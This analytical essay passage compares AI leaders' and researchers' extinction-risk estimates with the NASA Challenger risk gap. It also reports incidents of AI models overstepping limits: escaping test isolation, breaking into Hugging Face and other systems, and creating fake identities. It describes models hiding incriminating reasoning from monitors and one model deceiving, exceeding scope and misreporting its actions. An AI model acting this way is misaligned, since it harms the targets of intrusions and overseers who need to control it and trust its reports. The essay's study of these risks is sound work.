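Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part in the survey because he thought many questions assumed the outlook of an "AI-doomer". If other researchers like him also declined, the true median would be lower than 5 percent, and the leaders' estimates would be even further above it.

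AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a good answer to the part of this objection about who replied. The survey invitation did not mention risk, and about 15 percent of the roughly 20,000 people contacted replied. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median, 5 percent, as everyone else, so committed worriers cannot have produced it. The medians for industry and for academia were both at least 5 percent. The *FAQ* is weaker on framing, because a question about extinction may lead people to take extinction more seriously than they otherwise would.

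A team at University College London avoided that problem by asking more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team concluded that most of them were not concerned about the existential threat. The two surveys are compatible, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about harms already happening. The team also wrote that "the loud voices of a few powerful people", some of whom lead AI companies, were drowning out the wide range of views among researchers (Tech Brew (2025)). On that account, the leaders talk in extremes, which is nearly the opposite of Feynman's complaint. AI Impacts points out that only 4 percent of those invited answered the London survey.

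This evidence is somewhat old. AI Impacts ran another wave of its survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, gives their median probability that by 2100 AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. The median was 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid, meaning that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Even the higher figure is well below Amodei's.

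In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This policy preference does not reveal how large they think the risk is, but it puts them on the same side as the chief executives who had called for a slowdown two months earlier.

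An older and much smaller survey did record where people worked. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, surveyed people who studied the long-term effects of AI at OpenAI, DeepMind and several research institutes, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 70 percent among MIRI's staff and 26 percent among OpenAI's. Only 27 respondents named an employer, five of them MIRI, so these medians are uncertain. Bensinger distinguished technical researchers from those who worked on strategy, but did not compare managers with the people they managed.

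### Differences between companies

Here are the main comparisons, with NASA's for scale. The AI figures refer to different events and periods, so the ratios are only rough.

| Comparison | Higher figure | Lower figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, per flight | Engineers, 1 in 100 | Managers, 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Within Anthropic | Amodei, 25% | Hubinger, over 10% | Under 2.5 |
| Amodei and AI researchers | Amodei, 25% | Median researcher, 5% | 5 |
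| Musk and AI researchers | Musk, up to 20% | Median researcher, 5% | Up to 4 |
| Researchers at two employers, 2021 | MIRI, median 70% | OpenAI, median 26% | 2.7 |
| Scientists at two companies | Hubinger (Anthropic), over 10% | LeCun (Meta), under 0.01% | Over 1,000 |

Two AI scientists differ in their risk estimates by a ratio as large as NASA's, and neither man's rank can explain the difference. *The AI Risk Spectrum* listed Yann LeCun's estimate as below 0.01 percent when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, and Hubinger's is at least a thousand times higher. Engineers also disagreed about the Shuttle's engines, though by a smaller ratio, with Rocketdyne's about 33 times more optimistic than Marshall's.

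People also choose where to work. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone has a reason to join Anthropic, and someone who finds the idea silly might be happier at Meta. A company's staff and executives can therefore agree with each other while both disagree with their counterparts at another company. Comparing all the industry's researchers with all its executives would then mainly measure which companies were in the sample.

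A thousandfold gap like NASA's between the probabilities that staff and their leader give is also impossible unless the leader puts the risk at 0.1 percent or less. If Amodei says 25 percent, a researcher who is certain of catastrophe gives a probability only four times his. The gap can be larger when measured in odds, but researchers would still have to be about 99.7 percent sure of catastrophe for their odds to be a thousand times his.

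Meta is therefore a more natural place than Anthropic to look for a gap like NASA's. Its chief executive has been dismissive of the risk, and according to Nolan, senior Meta researchers signed the July letter about pacing AI development. But Meta's most prominent scientist in 2025 gave one of the lowest risk estimates on record, so the company's researchers can hardly have been united against their chief executive.

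Smaller gaps remain possible. If leaders said 5 percent while their researchers believed 30, the two groups would disagree seriously, even though their estimates differed only by a factor of six. The survey medians cannot rule this out, because most AI researchers do not work for the leading developers, and those who do may be more worried than the rest.

### Whether the high figures are marketing

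All of this assumes that the leaders mean what they say. According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. If executives inflate the risk as marketing, their public figures aren't evidence of what they believe. Amodei, for example, might say 25 percent in public and privately think 1 in 1,000. His public estimate of the risk would then be higher than his private one, the reverse of what Feynman suspected at NASA.

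In September 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research released video testimonies in which current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind said their fears about AI were sincere and not marketing. One of them, DeepMind research scientist Neel Nanda, put the chance of AI leading to human extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post). His figure is much the same as Hubinger's. Anthropic's share sale cannot explain both figures, because DeepMind belongs to Google, which has been a public company for decades.

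But researchers can be sincere while their employers are cynical, so the testimonies do not settle what the executives think. Altman's record is better evidence. He called AI a threat to human existence in 2015, when he had no AI company to promote. He became more cheerful as OpenAI grew, and his September 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. If fear sold products, he would have had reason to talk about it more as he had more to sell. Other executives who stood to gain a great deal from AI did not take up the theme either. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI runs on, told a *New Yorker* writer in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work".

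Altman's optimistic period is also a problem for the case that the gap is absent or reversed. It looks a little like an organisation playing down the danger as its need for money grew, as at NASA. But he may have changed his mind as he saw how the early models behaved.

Reuters also reported that Anthropic planned to warn prospective shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning seems unlikely to be advertising, but it does not show how likely Anthropic's leaders think a catastrophe is. Companies list even remote dangers in documents for investors to protect themselves against lawsuits.

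NASA's incentives were simpler, since admitting to a higher risk could only make its government funding harder to get. An AI developer has reasons both to overstate and to understate risk. Talk of danger can make its models sound formidable and attract researchers who care about safety, but it can also alarm customers and politicians. By September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was arranging a briefing for other senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers".

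The pressure to state a low risk is probably strongest for the products a company is selling now. Nolan noted that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to argue that safety and capability do not conflict, because more powerful models also seem better at following users' intentions most of the time. Amodei's 25 percent estimate was about how AI as a whole turns out, so a customer can believe it and still buy Claude. NASA's managers could not separate the overall risk from the risk of their product, because their estimate of 1 in 100,000 applied to the next launch. An executive who speaks openly about the risk of extinction could still be more confident than the company's researchers that its next model is safe to release.

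## Whether the estimates can be compared, and what release decisions show

NASA's engineers and managers gave different probabilities for the same event, the loss of a Shuttle on a single flight. The Shuttle kept flying, so its record eventually showed whose figure was closer. AI researchers and executives give a p(doom), their own probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, but each of them chooses the catastrophe and the time span. No such catastrophe has happened, so there is no record to check their figures against.

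### What a p(doom) measures

*Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a Simon Fraser University chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, warns readers to compare its figures carefully because the definitions of doom, the conditions and the time horizons vary. Definitions can differ even within one company. OpenAI has its own rules for severe risks and a second set for models covered by the European Union's AI Act, and it notes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

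Estimates can differ greatly just because they cover different time spans. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, as Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. If the risk is the same every year, 10 percent over ten years is about 1.05 percent a year (0.9895¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). At that rate, the total reaches 25 percent after 27 years and 54 percent by 2100. Dario Amodei set no time limit on his 25 percent. If he meant the same event over the next 27 years, his estimate would roughly match Hubinger's.

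The risk may well not be constant, however. If most of the danger falls in the few years when people first build superintelligence, the total for the century might be hardly higher than the total for the decade. The Shuttle's figures are easier to convert because flights can be counted. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, ten flights carry a 9.6 percent chance of at least one loss. The equivalent of a flight for AI is not obvious, but it could be a training run, a release or a year of use.

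The Forecasting Research Institute removed much of the ambiguity in its 2026 survey of AI experts. It fixed the event, a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and asked about three dates and two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best of them. These were the median answers:

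| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two people could accept every number in this table and still quote figures 125 times apart, if one meant 2030 after slow progress and the other meant 2100 after rapid progress. That difference is an eighth of the thousandfold gap at NASA. The severity of the event matters at least as much. When the institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, the median expert estimate was 62 percent.

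Matching the definitions can also reveal a bigger disagreement than the raw figures suggest. Hubinger's estimate is "above 10 percent" and the panel's highest median is 10 percent, but the panel's answers for rapid progress imply a risk of about 0.2 percent a year until 2050, or 2 percent over a decade. Hubinger's figure is at least five times that, and it is for the death of everyone rather than a tenth of humanity.

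The panel disagreed partly about how the world would react. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill so many people. The panel also disagreed about what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI, and some thought AI was becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. NASA could tell whether a Shuttle had returned safely without settling such questions.

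### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, studied the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. He surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, about a tenth of those he contacted, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements. The answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that had no goals of its own and could be switched off if it misbehaved. They tended to think that others overstated the catastrophic risks. The other group expected sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and gave safety research a higher priority.

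Answers differed widely by the kind of work people did. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The safety researchers' average is rough because there were only about ten of them, most from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

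The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the main ideas of AI safety. Of all respondents, 63 percent knew nothing about instrumental convergence or knew only its name. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. Field concluded that people who want to communicate the risks should start by explaining such concepts. His data do not show that learning the concepts makes people worried, though, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn them. The data also do not show whether the arguments are correct.

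If Field's pattern holds inside AI developers, the result of a Feynman-style poll would depend heavily on which engineers took part. Hubinger works on alignment and Samuel Marks on oversight, and people in such jobs might be more worried than their executives, while engineers who make products might be less worried. An outsider who asked only one of these groups could mistake a difference between two kinds of engineer for a gap between engineers and managers. Field did not compare ranks, so his survey cannot show how large a gap between engineers and managers would remain after allowing for the kind of work the engineers do.

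His respondents' answers also depended on how he asked the question. About 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. A person can reasonably hold both views, but a journalist could cite the same survey to show that experts are worried or that they are not.

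### What AI developers can count

Louis Ullian estimated the boosters' risk of failure by counting past rockets that had failed. AI developers can't estimate the risk of extinction this way, but they can count how often their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) do things they aren't permitted to do.

OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose that one kind of misbehaviour never occurred in 54,000 tasks. By the same formula as for the Shuttle, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no cases falls to 5 percent when the true rate is 1 in 18,000, so a higher rate would be unlikely. But if customers gave the model a million tasks a day,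 even a rate of 1 in 18,000 would mean about 55 incidents daily.

OpenAI also found that Astra had more control than Sol over its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of misbehaviour, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI pointed out that these findings came largely from tests in which it had asked the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer security and safety restrictions overall. Still, a fall in flags could mean that a model misbehaves less or that the monitors miss more. Ullian did not have this difficulty, because inspectors could see the erosion on an O-ring.

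Counts from different testers are harder to use. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cybersecurity tests. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the number of tests each model took, nobody can turn these counts into rates or conclude that Mythos is more dangerous.

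Even a precise rate of such incidents would not give the rate of catastrophe. Ullian used past rocket losses to predict future ones, but an agent that exceeds its authority is more like an eroded seal. No one could tell from the many leaks before Challenger how often a leak would destroy the vehicle.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey question about a smaller disaster, one with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, comes closer to a test. The experts gave a 62 percent chance that such a disaster will happen by 2050 and, if it does, a one-in-four chance that it will have happened by 2031. Together, these imply roughly a 15 percent chance of one by 2031. Asking both researchers and executives a few dozen such questions would show which group forecasts AI's failures better, though a single question would not show who is right about extinction.

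### Who decides, and by what rules

Staff and leaders can agree about a risk and still go ahead, so the parallel with NASA may lie more in decisions than in estimates. Decisions are also easier to observe. The best-known rules for them are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. A Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a powerful model needs, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Leaders can therefore overrule the safety group, as Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The group itself consists of OpenAI leaders, so a worried engineer might have to persuade managers both in the group and above it.

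OpenAI loosened its release criteria in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release any model it rated above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

OpenAI's own account, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, emphasized safeguards. OpenAI would now write a separate report on a model's safeguards and how well they worked, and the Safety Advisory Group would judge how much risk was left. This is a reasonable way to run a release process, and part of the loosening may be only a change of labels, if the safeguards bring a "high" model down to what OpenAI used to call "medium". But it replaces a fixed limit with a judgment. A commentary on the change, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*,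 objected that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Feynman objected on similar grounds to NASA's acceptance of cracked turbine blades.

The clause about rivals is harder to defend as a safety measure. A second dangerous model may add less danger than the first did, but it is still dangerous. The clause would let OpenAI relax its criteria to keep up with a competitor, much as NASA relaxed its criteria to keep to a launch schedule.

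The new criteria soon mattered, because in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, still in development, had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity. A model at that level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra within about a month. Before the release, it isolated the model more strictly, trained it to refuse harmful requests more reliably and extended its monitoring, and it limited who could use the most powerful cyber tools, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

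One could see this as normalization of deviance, in which a level of danger that once ruled out a release becomes acceptable, but it differs from NASA's case in two ways. OpenAI wrote the rule more than a year before any of its models reached the critical level in cybersecurity, whereas NASA changed its engine criteria after the cracks had appeared. OpenAI also acted in August simply because it could not exclude a danger, while NASA's officials had treated the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.

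### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards turned down. OpenAI later wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and that nobody had told them to target.

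OpenAI's first steps suggest it took the incident as a warning. It paused much of its model development for two weeks, as Seetharaman reported for Reuters. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), in August it was also keeping its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on hold, and many research projects had to wait until they met a stricter security standard. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI wrote that the break-in and the early evidence about Astra had underscored the growing risks.

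After running tests in hindsight, OpenAI believed that the safeguards on its public products "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident", Axios reported. That may be true, and it matters to customers, but it is less reassuring about the research itself. Developers have to turn safeguards down to find out what a model can do, and the danger is then inside the company. The isolation was meant for exactly that situation, and it failed, like the beam in Feynman's example that cracks under its expected load.

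OpenAI returned to work quickly, starting to train a still more powerful model on 28 August and releasing Astra six days later. The new safeguards may have been ready by then. Commercial pressure may also have played a part, since Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. The length of the pause cannot show which mattered more.

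Anthropic's response to its own incidents changed over the summer. In July it disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. It called them failures of operations more than of alignment, and in mid-August it still insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more weight on alignment. According to Hall, it now said that the faulty set-up had given the models access, but that their own biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to use it. NASA, by contrast, had counted fewer and fewer of its eng ​ine faults as failures.

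People disagree about whether these incidents are evidence about extinction. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that they had "generally been security incidents". If so, the remedy is better security, and someone could treat every break-in as a serious warning without raising their p(doom). Coxon and Hubinger see the incidents as early signs of a much larger failure. Both sides can still agree on what the agents did and on the need for better controls.

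### The model OpenAI held back

The best single piece of evidence against a NASA pattern is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. OpenAI had intended to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception, and it would go beyond what users had asked without checking back.

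*"More Deceptive Than Predecessor"* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported the actions it had taken. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

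In the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, technical staff reported a problem, the warning reached people who could act on it, and the company gave up a planned release. The night before the Challenger launch, the warning also reached such people, but they overruled it. The Astra decision is closer to one in 1984, when NASA halted a launch because its software team suspected a timing fault.

Critics could fairly say that OpenAI gave up little by this decision. It already had a strong product in GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for less than four weeks, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while politicians and the public were watching the company closely. This is also only one case, and the decisions reported in the press are probably not a fair sample, because outsiders may never hear of it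 when a company overrules its researchers and nothing goes wrong.

OpenAI justified the release of GPT-6 Astra partly by showing that it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it faulted GPT-6.1 Astra partly for behaving worse than the model before it. Requiring each model to behave at least as well as its predecessor prevents decline, but it does not show that the first model was safe. The same rate of misbehaviour can also do more harm as models become more capable. NASA made this kind of mistake when it judged each new case of seal erosion against earlier flights that had survived it.

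On the same day that it confirmed the decision, OpenAI went further and argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It hoped that these would one day become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI. Developers would have to assess safety during training, because the Hugging Face break-in had shown that a model can do damage before release. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

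These changes narrow the gap between belief and decision but do not close it. OpenAI can hold back a model that fails its tests and keep training stronger ones, even while its leaders fear where the whole process leads. Jain's stated reasons concerned how one model had behaved, not anyone's p(doom). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. He also conceded that the leading developers "largely set their own rules", so OpenAI decides for itself which safeguards are sufficient.

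### Asking the engineers

Feynman learned what Marshall's engineers thought because he came from outside and asked each of them to write down a number. Outsiders could now do something similar at OpenAI. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes how Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols for these assessments provide for discussions with employees.

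Such assessors could ask researchers and executives separately the same precise question, such as how likely an OpenAI agent is to break into another organisation's systems in the next twelve months. The answers would show whether the two groups disagreed, and a year later the assessors would begin to learn which group's estimate was closer. If they asked about extinction instead, they could still find a disagreement, but they could not learn which group was right.

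Whoever collects the estimates would have to do so privately and before any discussion, because an engineer may hesitate to give a number that could delay a colleague's release or lower the value of everyone's shares. They would also have to ask people outside the safety teams, because Field's groups differed so much. Even honest answers can be too low, as the Shuttle engineers' 1 in 100 probably was for the early flights.
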